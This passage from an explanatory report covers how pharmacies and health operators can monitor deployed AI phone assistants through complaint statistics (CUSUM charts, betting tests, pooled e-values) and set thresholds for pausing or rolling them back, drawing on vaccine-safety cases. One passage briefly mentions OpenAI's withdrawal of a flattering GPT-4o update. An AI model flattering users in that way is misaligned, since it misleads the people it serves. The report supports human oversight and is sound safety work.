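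A pharmacy could borrow the idea by tracking complaints that the update could not have affected, such as those about parking. If parking complaints have tripled too, customers have probably become more willing to complain. The chain also has to decide how to handle corrections. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that sequential tests usually assume the data behind earlier checks will not change. But a pharmacy may merge duplicates or reclassify a complaint weeks later.

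The longer MaxSPRT runs, the worse it becomes at detecting a new fault. If the assistant worked normally for nine months and complaints tripled in the tenth, the chain would have 48 complaints against 40 expected, and the LLR would be only 0.8. The chain should therefore restart the test at every update. For faults that can begin at any time, such as when a speech-recognition supplier changes its model unannounced, a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart works better.

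*Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) describes the method for surgeons who want to track their complications. The chart keeps a running score that rises after each bad outcome and falls slightly after each good one. The score never drops below zero, so a long run of good outcomes can't hide a later run of bad ones. When the score crosses a control limit, the team investigates and resets the chart.

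For the chain, a chart designed to detect a doubling would add ln 2, or 0.69, for each complaint and subtract 1 for every 12,500 calls. In a usual month, the additions total 2.8 and the subtractions 4, so the score stays near zero. In the month after the update, it would rise by about 4.3. A low control limit catches problems sooner but gives more false alarms. Any chart will eventually give one if it runs long enough, so the chain has to choose how often it can tolerate them.

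### Comparing who complains with who calls

A chain installing its first assistant has no usual number of complaints to compare against. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, by Jessica Dai, Paula Gradu, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, describes a test that doesn't need one. The test checks whether any group's share of the reports is larger than its share of the users, so the operator needs to know each group's share of its users.

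Suppose callers over 75 make 20% of the invented chain's calls but 60% of its complaints. They complain at three times the average rate. The assistant might make three times as many errors with them, or they might be three times as ready to complain about the same errors. Dai, Gradu, Raji and Recht separate these explanations with the report-to-incidence ratio, *ρ*:

*ρ* = probability that a user files a report ÷ probability that a user suffers the harm

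This differs from the reporting share because it also counts mistaken reports from people who suffered no harm. If *ρ* is the ratio for all users and *ρ*_G the ratio for one group, then

group's share of reports ÷ group's share of users = relative risk × (*ρ*_G ÷ *ρ*)

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. The operator can observe the left-hand side. It can't observe *ρ*_G ÷ *ρ* from complaints alone, so it has to assume an upper limit, *b*. If the test then shows that the group's share of reports is at least *β* times its share of users, it follows that

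relative risk ≥ *β* ÷ *b*

With *β* = 1.5 and *b* = 1.25, the older callers' risk would be at least 1.2 times the average. But if they might file 1.5 times as many complaints per error as the average caller, the chain could conclude only that their relative risk is at least 1, which is no evidence of extra errors. The chain should therefore set *β* to *b* times the smallest relative risk it considers unacceptable.

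### How the betting test works

The researchers give several ways to run the test, and the most useful is based on betting. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical methods, explains the idea using a gambler who bets against a hypothesis in a game that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. Large winnings are evidence that the hypothesis is false.

Here the hypothesis is that the group's share of reports is no more than *β* times its share of users. For callers over 75, with *β* = 1.5, that means no more than 30% of complaints. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on each new complaint coming from an older caller. After each complaint, the logarithm of the gambler's money changes by

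ln[1 + *λ* × (*x* − *β* × group's share of users)]

where *x* is 1 if the complaint came from the group and 0 if it did not, and *λ* is the size of the bet, from 0 to 1. With a fixed bet of 0.4, the money grows by a factor of 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 1.28 after a complaint from an older caller, and shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.88 after any other. If exactly 30% of complaints came from older callers, the average factor would be 0.3 × 1.28 + 0.7 × 0.88 = 1, so the gambler would neither gain nor lose on average.

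In a fair game, the chance that $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the gambler plays. The chain can therefore check after every complaint. If it watches several groups, it runs a separate bet for each and raises the threshold to

ln(number of groups ÷ *α*)

where *α* is the acceptable chance of flagging any group wrongly. With ten groups and *α* = 0.05, the threshold is ln 200, or 5.3, so the gambler has to turn $1 into $200.

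If 60% of complaints come from older callers, each complaint adds an average of 0.6 × ln 1.28 + 0.4 × ln 0.88 = 0.097 to the running total. It therefore takes about 5.3 ÷ 0.097 = 55 complaints to reach 5.3. At 12 complaints a month, that is four to five months, though it could easily take three and a half or six by chance.

The published method does better by adjusting the bet. It starts with a bet of zero, then raises the bet when earlier complaints suggest that the group is overrepresented and lowers it when they don't. For the older callers, this would cut the number of complaints needed to about 40. If the chain monitored only that one group, even the fixed bet would need only about 31 complaints, so monitoring the other nine groups adds two months to the chain's wait.

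The result depends on whether the chain uses older people's share of calls or their share of refill orders. Many younger callers may only want the opening hours, so if people over 75 made 20% of the calls but placed 35% of the refill orders, the fair comparison for refill errors would be 35%. With *β* = 1.5, older callers would then have to exceed 52.5% of complaints instead of 30%, and the fixed bet would need about 525 complaints, or more than three and a half years' worth. Repeated complaints could also distort the result, because one older customer who complained ten times would multiply the gambler's money by almost 12.

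As well as grouping people by personal characteristics, the researchers suggest grouping them by the batch of a medicine they received, to find out whether the manufacturer had made that batch badly. A pharmacy that updated half its stores first could likewise group customers by the version of the software they used.

### The test on vaccine reports

The researchers tried their method on a harm that doctors have since confirmed. COVID-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The first evidence came from doctors' case reports in early 2021, and later studies found that young men were most at risk.

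The researchers ran the test on the myocarditis reports from VAERS, the American database of adverse events after vaccination, in the order the reports had arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and estimated each group's share of the vaccinated population from government figures. They set *β* at 2 or more, assuming that no group would file mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate of all reporting.

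Besides the betting test, they ran two versions of a simpler test that counts each group's reports. One has a strict guarantee against false alarms, while the other is faster but has only an approximate guarantee when there are few reports. All three tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The table gives the number of reports each test needed and the date in 2021 when it would have raised the alarm.

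| *β* | Approximate counting test | Strict counting test | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 34 (22 February) | 69 (28 March) | 61 (23 March) |
| 2.5 | 49 (10 March) | 74 (31 March) | 69 (28 March) |
| 3.0 | 70 (30 March) | 111 (20 April) | 80 (5 April) |

The tests flagged boys aged 12 to 17 later, after 241 to 612 reports, partly because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May. The order of the reports also affected how quickly the tests flagged a group. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times and set *β* at 2, the betting test flagged a group within 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles, the approximate test in all 100, and the strict counting test in about 20.

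Needing so few reports is impressive, but the researchers had hindsight. They knew to look at myocarditis, while an analyst in February 2021 would have had many other symptoms to watch. They also accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm, which puts the threshold for 29 groups and one symptom at ln 290, or 5.7. An analyst watching 100 symptoms would have needed to reach 10.3, so the alarm would have come later. The researchers suggest that the early case reports could have led someone to focus on myocarditis, which seems plausible. A pharmacy could similarly use one worrying complaint to choose what to test, as long as it left that complaint out of the test.

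### Small operators and pooled evidence

VAERS collected 61 reports of a rare condition by late March because it covered the whole country. A doctors' practice that gets two complaints a month about its AI receptionist would need more than two years to collect 55, and its supplier would probably have replaced the software several times by then. The test is close to useless for an operator of that size, which would do better to read each complaint and listen to the call.

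Even a large chain would struggle to detect problems affecting small groups. Suppose people with impaired speech made 2% of the calls and 6% of the complaints. They would be as overrepresented as the callers over 75, but with the same fixed bet the test would need about 640 complaints, which would take more than four years to collect. The largest possible bet would reduce this only to about 440 complaints.

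The obvious solution is to pool complaints. Ten chains of the same size using the same assistant would together have 55 in about two weeks. They would have to agree on the groups, on *β* and on what counts as a complaint, and allow for differences between chains. For example, if one chain had many older customers and an unusually easy complaints form, older people would be overrepresented in the pool even if the assistant served every age equally well.

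The betting test can avoid some of these problems. The gambler's money is an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. The product of independent e-values is also an e-value, according to *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026). Each chain could therefore run the test on its own complaints, compare them with its own mix of callers, and share only the resulting e-value.

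Three chains that had each turned $1 into $6 would have a combined result of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, above the threshold of 200. They could reach it in about seven weeks instead of four to five months, without showing one another any customer's complaint. The combined result would indicate that at least one chain had the problem, but not which one. Including a chain without the problem would also weaken the evidence. If older callers made only 20% of that chain's complaints, its $1 would typically have shrunk to about 40 cents by then, and the combined result would be only 6 × 6 × 0.4, or about 14.

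The supplier is in the best position to organise this, since it already deals with every chain that uses its software. Few suppliers seem prepared for it. Most refill assistants are not registered with the FDA, and even among AI healthcare tools that are, only 9% had a plan for monitoring after release, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025).

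### When the people harmed do not complain

The limit *b* keeps an operator from blaming the assistant when a group merely complains more than others, but it doesn't correct for a group that complains less. The test may never flag such a group. If it does, the conclusion still holds, and the true risk is even higher than *β* ÷ *b* suggests.

This is a serious weakness for voice assistants, because the people they can't understand are often the least able to complain. Emma's trouble with regional accents became known largely because local watchdogs went out and asked patients.

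Suppose that callers with strong accents or impaired speech make 5,000 of the invented chain's 50,000 monthly calls, and that the assistant makes three times as many errors per call with them as with everyone else.

| | Callers it struggles to understand | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 5,000 (10%) | 45,000 (90%) |
| Errors | 60 | 180 |
| Errors per 1,000 calls | 12 | 4 |
| Share of errors that lead to a complaint | 2% | 6% |
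| Expected complaints | 1.2 (10%) | 10.8 (90%) |

The first group makes 10% of the calls and 10% of the complaints, so the test would find nothing unusual. Its relative risk is 2.5 (12 errors per 1,000 calls against an average of 4.8), but its report-to-incidence ratio is 0.4 times the average, so its complaint rate per call equals the average (2.5 × 0.4 = 1). Collecting more complaints would not help, nor would pooling them with complaints from other chains that had the same problem.

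The researchers acknowledge that groups report at different rates and that report data alone can't reveal those rates. Users of the test must therefore state their assumption as a value of *b*, which others can challenge. The researchers also recommend starting with a low *β* and rerunning the test with higher values, which is statistically valid and shows how much unequal reporting a finding could withstand.

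To see what happens when the wrong people report, they simulated complaints about American mortgage decisions from 2019. They counted it as harm when an applicant with a healthy debt-to-income ratio was refused. The data showed who had been refused and how much they owed, so the researchers could vary who complained and check whether the groups the test flagged had really fared worse.

In one simulation, 90% of refused applicants with healthy finances complained, compared with 10% of those who were struggling. With *β* = 1.2, the betting test took an average of 638 reports to flag its first group, which had a true relative risk of 1.70. When the researchers reversed the pattern, so that people with the weakest grievances complained most, the test took 403 reports and the relative risk was slightly lower, at 1.65.

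The approximate counting test was less robust. With the reversed pattern and *β* = 1.6, the first group it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05, so it was hardly worse off than anyone else. The betting test became very slow at high values of *β*. At *β* = 1.8, it needed more than 16,000 reports under the first pattern, far more than a pharmacy chain could expect to collect.

These results are more reassuring about mistaken complaints than about unreported harm. In the simulations, the chance of complaining depended on an applicant's finances, not directly on race, sex or age. The researchers did not test a group that suffered more harm and was less likely to complain.

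A pharmacy has to look for that harm directly. Reviewers who listened to 2,000 calls from each group in the table would expect to find about 24 errors in one group and 8 in the other, a difference that would be hard to miss. The chain probably has no record of who has an accent or impaired speech, but it could sample calls in which the assistant asked the caller to repeat something several times. It could also monitor performance in each group over time. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) did this on simulated data, using a CUSUM chart to watch for drift among patient groups that a scan-reading system handled poorly or had rarely encountered.

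### Aggregated individual reporting

Three of the four researchers have since joined Irene Chen, also of Berkeley, to propose a broader system in which the public reports problems with AI. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes its three components. People affected by a particular AI system report their own experiences with it, an administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the AI behaves, and certain findings lead to action, such as a return to an earlier version of the AI.

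Many complaints systems deal with each complaint separately but don't look for patterns across them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau collects complaints about banks and passes each one to the bank, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from studying the complaints together, although academics have found troubling patterns in them. A pharmacy makes the same mistake if it apologises to every customer who gets the wrong strength of a medicine but never checks whether the cases have a common cause.

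*Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, by Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), finds the same gap in regulation. They tested criteria for escalating AI incidents on ten cases, some real and some constructed. Rules that judge each incident separately, including those in the EU's AI Act, can miss harm that builds up from many small events, such as late refills, which would seldom qualify as serious incidents individually but might if a thousand were considered together.

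The administrator in Dai and colleagues' proposal could be the AI's developer, an organisation that uses it, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. A developer knows when it changed the software and can fix it, but it can also ignore or hide what it finds. An outsider can apply public or legal pressure but sees little beyond the reports. An organisation that uses the AI, such as a pharmacy chain, can't repair the model, but it has the call recordings and can switch the assistant off.

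Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may be poor evidence. People may file false ones to punish a company, as happens with online reviews, or may not report at all because the process is tiresome or they have never heard of it. False reports are less of a problem for a pharmacy than for most operators, because staff can check a complaint against the recording and the order. Missing reports are the bigger problem. Dai and colleagues would let relatives and other affected people report, which would help a patient who can't use the phone but has a carer who can. They also suggest offering a way to report at the end of every interaction. On a refill line, this could be a single key that callers can press even if the software doesn't understand them.

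The other objection is that nobody may act on the findings. Dai and colleagues argue that OpenAI's quick withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update is a poor guide to how companies will respond to other faults, because that one affected users of every kind and produced funny, shareable examples. Examples of a fault that affects a few people with impaired speech would be unlikely to spread in the same way. Even good statistics may not prompt a company to act. Data from volunteers using a Mozilla browser extension showed that YouTube's algorithm recommended a disproportionate share of the videos they regretted watching, and that people in non-English-speaking countries fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything because of the study.

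Outside administrators also run out of money. Dai and colleagues cite UberCheats, a defunct browser extension that checked drivers' pay. They know of no system in mainstream use that combines individual reports about an AI product in the way they propose, and they accept that the idea can only be tested by building some. Healthcare may be a good place to try, since VAERS already has all three components and is run by two government agencies.

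## When reports should trigger a pause or rollback

When a rise in complaints sets off an alarm, the operator has to decide what to stop, how quickly, and what patients will use instead. It can make most of these decisions before the supplier has a product to defend and customers are angry.

### Four ways to stop an assistant

Restoring an earlier version of the software disrupts callers least, since they may not notice. But the supplier usually controls which version a pharmacy uses, and may depend on a speech or language model that another company can change or retire. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), advises healthcare organisations to make suppliers announce any version change that could affect safety. A pharmacy's contract should also require the supplier to keep the previous version ready and restore it within a day.

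Rolling back to an earlier version also restores its faults. If the invented chain went back to the version that named each drug, fewer customers would approve refills they didn't need, but the agent would again risk telling a neighbour what someone takes. And if the underlying model has changed in the meantime, nobody will have tested the earlier version with the new model. Shah and colleagues test each version of their scribe on 823 cases before release. The computing costs about $3,600, but writing the tests took 20 clinicians 919 hours.

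The chain could instead turn off one function, such as phoning patients or ordering insulin and blood thinners, and let the agent keep handling other refills and questions about opening hours. Kinney did something similar when it took Burt off the phones but kept the refill texts. This works only if the supplier has built a separate switch for each function and the remaining functions don't share the fault.

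At three minutes each, routing 50,000 calls a month to people would take 2,500 hours, or about 17 full-time employees. If the chain routed only the 5% of calls that involve the most dangerous drugs, it would need about 125 hours a month, less than one full-time employee. A doctors' practice that bought an AI receptionist because its staff kept leaving may not have even that much staff time.

Switching the assistant off completely is quick, but callers then depend on whatever backup exists. A Canadian government directive quoted in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023) requires contingency plans or backup systems for automated decision systems that become unavailable. Joyce and colleagues ask the same of health systems. But a backup can become outdated when nobody uses it. The old touch-tone menu, for example, may still list a store that closed last year. The chain could check for such errors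 by sending a few hundred calls to the menu every quarter.

| Action | What it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier version | A supplier that has kept it, and an underlying model that still runs | Old faults return |
| Remove one function | A separate switch for that function | Other functions may share the fault |
| Route calls to people | Enough trained staff | Longer waits |
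| Switch the assistant off | A working fallback | Callers lose whatever the assistant did well |

### What regulators, hospitals and vendors have published

As of December 2026, no regulator, health system or AI vendor appears to have published a threshold number of complaints or harm reports for rolling back a conversational assistant, though several have published similar rules.

Utah's contract with Doctronic is the most detailed for a refill system. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires doctors to review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy, every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it does, and then 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI and how often pharmacists ask for a doctor. It sets no threshold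 on these measures that would stop the programme, although the state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

The gap mattered in April 2026, when the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. (The state's reply dates the board's letter to 20 April, although press coverage put the request in March.) The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), arguing that doctors were still approving every renewal and that the state could change or cancel the pilot "if safety benchmarks are not met". The first argument is a good one, since a doctor who catches an error prevents the harm, but the second is hard to assess without knowing the benchmarks.

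Officials should set the threshold for a pause or rollback before they see the results. Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, reports that doctors agreed with the AI in 91% of cases at first and in 97% after a second review. If Utah had required 95% agreement, the programme would have failed on the first figure and passed on the second, so an official who chose the threshold after seeing both could justify either decision.

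The board also warned that patients who keep renewing a prescription without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. No complaints threshold would catch this harm, because these patients get the tablets they asked for and have no reason to complain.

Other organisations describe what a threshold should do but don't set one. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) tells health systems to establish rollback procedures and identify the thresholds that would trigger them. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring plans at Stanford Health Care, each of which specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they should do. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of that framework, mentions a "75-125% Performance Acceptance Band" for retraining or retiring a system, but doesn't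 explain what the percentages measure. Dai and colleagues list rollback as a possible response to reports of widespread dangerous behaviour by ChatGPT, but give no numerical threshold.

The clearest thresholds are for technical failures. Censinet, a vendor, suggests an alert or automatic shutdown if fewer than 95% of attempts to write to patients' records succeed for more than five minutes. This test would miss an assistant that saved the wrong dose every time, because each attempt would still count as a success. Censinet also describes a hospice screening tool whose owners adjust or retire it if too many clinicians mark its suggestions "Not relevant". That is much closer to a complaints threshold, but Censinet doesn't give the number.

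### A rule in three tiers

The hypothetical chain could set its own trigger for each level of harm. The numbers below are chosen for its 50,000 calls and 4 expected complaints a month.

| Harm | Example | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | A double-strength order for a blood thinner, even if staff caught it | One credible report | Pause the function at once |
| Moderate | A wrong or missed refill of an ordinary medicine | 10 complaints in a calendar month | Decide on a rollback within a day |
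| Minor | Callers have to repeat themselves | A sustained rise | Repair the fault, and roll back if the repair fails |

A report is credible if the call took place and neither the recording nor the order contradicts it. Checking this should take about an hour. If the recording is missing, the chain should assume the report is true, because otherwise it would benefit from deleting recordings. The chain doesn't need to prove that the assistant caused the harm before pausing the function. Pausing it doesn't remove any legal duty to report the event.

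Two research designs separate single events from trends in a similar way. *ClinGuard* (2026), a design for software that coordinates care, evaluates events such as a failed delivery as they arrive and aims to take only seconds to reduce the software's freedom to act. It uses a cumulative sum to detect slower changes. *Policy Cards* (2025) describes a triage agent that triggers its backout plan if it makes a diagnosis, prescribes a drug or triages a patient without having their vital signs. Both designs rely on events that software can detect by itself. A refill agent can detect that a date of birth is missing, but it can't detect that it has confidently misheard one drug name as another, so the patient or pharmacist has to catch that error.

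The serious-harm rule would sometimes pause an assistant that was working normally. If people report 5% of errors, the chain's usual 4 complaints a month represent 80 errors. If one error in 100 could cause serious harm, there would be an average of 0.8 such errors a month. The rule would trigger about once every two years if people reported 5% of these potentially serious errors, and about once every six months if they reported 20%. These would be false alarms in the statistical sense, because the rate of harm had not risen. They seem tolerable if each pause affects one function and lasts a day or two.

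A serious error by the agent can warrant a pause even though a pharmacy wouldn't close its counter over the same error by a pharmacist, because a software fault can repeat the error on every similar call, in every store, until someone changes the software. The chain can test for this by replaying the call to the agent with the same words and prescription record. If the error recurs, the function should stay off. If it doesn't recur in a few dozen attempts with different voices, the chain has reason to switch the function back on and monitor it more closely.

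The rule would have paused Tessa the day Sharon Maxwell posted her screenshots, which is roughly what happened. It would have helped less with patients whose speech Emma could not recognise, and the moderate tier would have caught their complaints only if the person sorting them saw a misheard medicine order as a safety issue.

Truly minor complaints are too common and too varied for a monthly limit to be useful. The chain usually gets 46 complaints a month about matters other than refill errors. If it got 55, 57 and 60 in three successive months, no single month would look unusual, but the total would be 172 instead of the expected 138. Chance would produce a total that high only about 3 times in 1,000. The cumulative sum chart used for surgical complications would also detect this rise. A rollback over complaints about hold music would be excessive, but a sustained rise shows that customers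 are getting more frustrated, and frustrated customers hang up before ordering their medicine.

### Choosing the number of complaints

If complaints arrive independently at an average of *μ* a month, the probability of getting exactly *k* is

*μ*^*k* × e^(−*μ*) ÷ *k*!

With *μ* = 4, the probability of 10 or more complaints in a month is 0.8%, so an alarm set at 10 would sound falsely about one month in 120. If errors triple and customers report the same share of them, *μ* rises to 12 and the alarm sounds in 76% of months. If errors triple but customers report half as large a share, *μ* rises only to 6 and the alarm sounds in 8% of months.

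| Alarm at | False alarm in a usual month | Catches a tripling of errors | Catches a tripling if the reporting share halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 complaints | 11% | 95% | 39% |
| 8 complaints | 5% | 91% | 26% |
| 10 complaints | 0.8% | 76% | 8% |
| 12 complaints | 0.1% | 54% | 2% |

The chain's 12 complaints after the update exceed the limit of 10. The chain can act as soon as the tenth complaint arrives, because the month's total can't fall after that. If the complaints arrived evenly, the tenth would come around day 25. The sequential test described earlier would have signalled about five days sooner, but a store manager can apply a monthly limit without software and explain it to the supplier in one sentence.

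The limit has to change with the number of calls. At 100,000 calls, the chain would expect 8 complaints, and an alarm at 16 would have the same false-alarm rate of 0.8%. It would also catch a tripling 97% of the time, because random variation is proportionally smaller in larger counts. An operator with an eighth of the chain's calls would expect one complaint every two months. Even an alarm at 3 a month would catch a tripling only 19% of the time, so that operator should rely mainly on the serious-harm rule.

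### When the count misleads

An operator can lower the complaint count by making it harder to complain. It might remove a phone number from the receipt or add two pages to a form, perhaps without meaning to hide anything. If the share of errors that people report fell to a third of its previous level, three times as many errors would still produce the usual 4 complaints, and the chain would see no change in the count.

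One remedy is to treat too few complaints as a warning too. In a usual month, the chain has only a 1.8% chance of receiving none, so it should check the complaints line after a month without any. Shah and colleagues also warn that an absence of feedback can mean users have disengaged. But this is a weak safeguard, because even if the reporting share halved, only 14% of months would pass without a complaint. Regular audits of calls are much better. If an audit showed that the share had halved, the chain would expect 2 complaints instead of 4. It could then lower the limit to 6, which would catch a tripling 55% of the time and raise a false alarm in 1.7% of months.

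It also helps if the people counting reports have no stake in the result. Joyce and colleagues recommend that one team run an AI tool and a separate team oversee it, with no shared members if possible. When staff at Duke Health flag AI involvement in the ordinary safety reporting system, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the investigation. An internal oversight team still works for the operator, though, and may hear the same arguments about cost.

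Utah went further by creating a complaint route outside the company. Doctronic must tell patients, before they use its renewal service, that they can complain to the state's AI office, and it must forward any complaints it receives. About three months into the pilot, the office had received inquiries about customer support but no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The inquiries suggest that patients could find the route, but they don't show that a patient with the wrong tablets would think to use it, and the company could still be slow to forward complaints. Even so, this route protects patients better than anything inside the company, because Doctronic can't reduce direct complaints to the state by changing its own form.

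Campaigns can inflate the count. Suppose an online group that dislikes automated phone lines persuades six people to file invented complaints about wrong doses. Added to the usual four, these would set off the alarm 57% of the time. The chain can reduce this risk by merging duplicates and checking each complaint against the call recording and the order. Most invented complaints would fail this check because they would have no matching call.

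Checking complaints works less well when a campaign tells real victims where to complain. Their complaints are true, but the count rises because the reporting share has risen. If that share doubled, the chain would expect 8 complaints a month with no change in the assistant, and the alarm would sound in 28% of months. The chain should still investigate these complaints, which may be the best information it has ever had about its errors, and then use an audit to decide whether the error rate has changed. The serious-harm rule should apply regardless of who encouraged the patient to complain.

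Staff may also stop responding if most alarms are false. Suppose errors triple in one month out of every 25. With a limit of 10, about 80% of alarms would be real. Lowering the limit to 7 would catch more of the bad months, but only about 27% of alarms would be real, and a manager who had investigated several false ones might reasonably put off the next. Keeping more counts also produces more false alarms. If the chain kept 20 separate counts for different regions or kinds of error, each with the same 0.8% false-alarm rate, it would get about two false alarms a year instead of one every ten years.

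The chain can limit this by tracking few counts, setting stricter limits when it adds more, and naming one person who must respond to each alarm. *ClinGuard* also monitors for signs of alert fatigue and can reduce the software's autonomy when they appear. This is sensible because a system that depends on human checks becomes more dangerous when people stop making them. Stricter limits also miss more real faults, so they are easier to defend for moderate harm, where an audit may still find the fault, than for harm that could kill someone.

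### Weighing a rollback against the fallback

An alarm is a reason to consider a rollback, but the alternative may be worse. The chain should roll back if

chance that the signal is real × errors avoided during the investigation > harm done by the fallback

If 5% of errors lead to a complaint, the rise from 4 to 12 complaints a month means 160 extra errors a month, or 80 during a two-week investigation. With a 50% chance that the rise reflects a real problem, rolling back would prevent an average of 40 errors. Rolling back is therefore the right choice unless the fallback would cause more than 40 comparable harms.

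The 50% mostly reflects doubt about whether errors rose or people only reported a larger share of them. In a usual month, the probability of getting 12 or more complaints by chance is only about 1 in 1,000. Listening to the 12 calls could resolve much of this doubt in an afternoon. If the assistant orders the wrong strength in the same way in nine of them, the chance that the signal is real approaches 100%, and the fallback would have to cause nearly 80 harms to be the worse choice.

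The chain takes about 25,000 calls in two weeks, so a touch-tone menu would cause 40 harms in that time if one caller in 625 gave up and went without a medicine. Callers who can't use a keypad or who need another language would be most at risk. Utah's AI office has received anecdotal praise for Doctronic's multilingual support and round-the-clock availability, which a human receptionist might not provide. The chain should measure in advance how many people abandon calls to its fallback menu.

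The choice of rollback matters as much as the probability that the signal is real. Restoring an earlier version that worked well causes little extra harm, so even a 10% probability, which corresponds to 8 avoided errors, could be enough to justify it, whereas closing the phone line might not be justified even at 90%. The low risk of restoring an earlier version is a good reason to pay a supplier to keep it available.

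The result depends most on the share of errors that customers report. If they report 20%, two weeks bring 20 extra errors, and the limit on harms from the fallback is 10. If they report 1%, there are 400 extra errors and the limit is 200. The length of the investigation matters less, because the errors avoided and the harm from the fallback both grow with time. A longer investigation mainly helps to justify the one-off trouble of switching.

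"Comparable" also requires a judgement about severity. Suppose the 80 extra errors are 60 missed refills and 20 wrong strengths, and the chain's pharmacists consider one wrong strength as bad as five missed refills. The errors then equal 160 missed refills, so at a 50% chance, the fallback is the better choice if it would cause the equivalent of fewer than 80. Other pharmacists might choose a different weight, but the chain should write one down in advance. Otherwise, people will tend to choose whichever weight supports the decision they already prefer.

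### Two vaccine pauses

Health authorities have faced the same choice with much more at stake. In July 1999 the CDC recommended postponing the use of RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Fifteen vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. All recovered, but eight needed surgery, according to the CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*.

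A simple limit on the count would not have raised an alarm. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and in New York before the vaccine, intussusception put 51 of every 100,000 infants in hospital each year. In the week after a dose, chance alone would therefore produce

1,500,000 × (51 ÷ 100,000) ÷ 52 ≈ 15 cases

VAERS had received 11 reports that fit these figures, but the CDC knew that doctors did not report every case. If they had reported half, there would have been 22 cases.

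Two other sources also suggested a higher rate after vaccination. In the week after a dose, the rate was 314 per 100,000 infant-years at a health organisation in Northern California and 292 in Minnesota, compared with 45 among unvaccinated infants in the Californian group. These rates were based on one infant in California and three in Minnesota, and neither study found a statistically significant difference. The CDC found the agreement between the three sources worrying enough to act. A pause also carried little risk, because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country.

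By 15 October, VAERS had 57 confirmed or presumptive cases that began within a week of vaccination, and 29 of those infants had needed surgery, according to Relias Media's *Rotavirus Vaccine*. The July announcement had asked doctors to report cases, so some of the increase probably came from better reporting. But chance would produce about 15 cases, so better reporting of coincidences could not explain 57. The CDC withdrew its recommendation a week later, and the manufacturer took the vaccine off the market.

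The decision suited the United States, where rotavirus killed about 20 children a year, compared with an estimated 600,000 worldwide. A country with many of those deaths could have applied the same reasoning to the same evidence and decided to keep vaccinating, because going without a vaccine was far more dangerous there.

Regulators acted faster, and on fewer reports, with the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine. On 13 April 2021 the CDC and FDA recommended a pause after six women developed rare blood clots with low platelet counts. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses (Fortune, *6 blood clot cases force U.S. to pause Johnson & Johnson*, 2021). The next day, the government's advisers asked for more evidence (Neergaard and Stobbe, *U.S. officials say they need more time to weigh J&J vaccine risks*, 2021). The agencies lifted the pause on 23 April, and the FDA added a warning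 about the clots (Grens, *US Health Authorities Ask for Pause in J&J COVID-19 Vaccination*).

The statistician Nate Silver attacked the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause on the day it began. "This is going to get people killed," he wrote (quoted in The Hill's *Panic porn*, 2021), and he predicted that it would make people more hesitant about vaccines. The first objection depends on comparing about one clot per million doses with the deaths that a slower vaccination campaign would cause. An analysis in Fortune (2021) accepted that the delay could in theory cause as many deaths as the clots, but considered the practical risk to the campaign modest. It also noted that all six cases were in women under 50. If such women had received a quarter of the doses, their risk was about one in 280,000, compared with one in 1.1 million for all recipients. Experts interviewed in *Despite incredibly low blood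 clot risks, the J&J vaccine pause was warranted* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2021) supported the decision.

Later figures support the agencies' case for the pause. By April 2022 they had confirmed 60 cases, nine of them fatal, among 18.6 million doses, or about one in 310,000. That is nearly four times the rate known when the pause began. Silver's arithmetic was reasonable for six cases, but the first reports of a rare harm seldom include every case. The figures don't show how many people caught COVID-19 because of a cancelled appointment, so they can't prove that the pause saved lives overall.

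The evidence on how a pause affects trust is mixed. *Public confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine has dropped* (Mukherjee, 2021), an article in *Fortune*, reported that polls suggested a sharp fall in confidence in that vaccine, while the White House promoted polling that showed rising confidence in COVID-19 vaccines. Both could be true, since a pause may reassure people that someone is monitoring safety but put them off the paused product. A pharmacy chain might see the same after a rollback, with customers trusting its pharmacists more and its phone agent less. Some customers would then stop calling the agent, which is a smaller loss than a missed vaccination.

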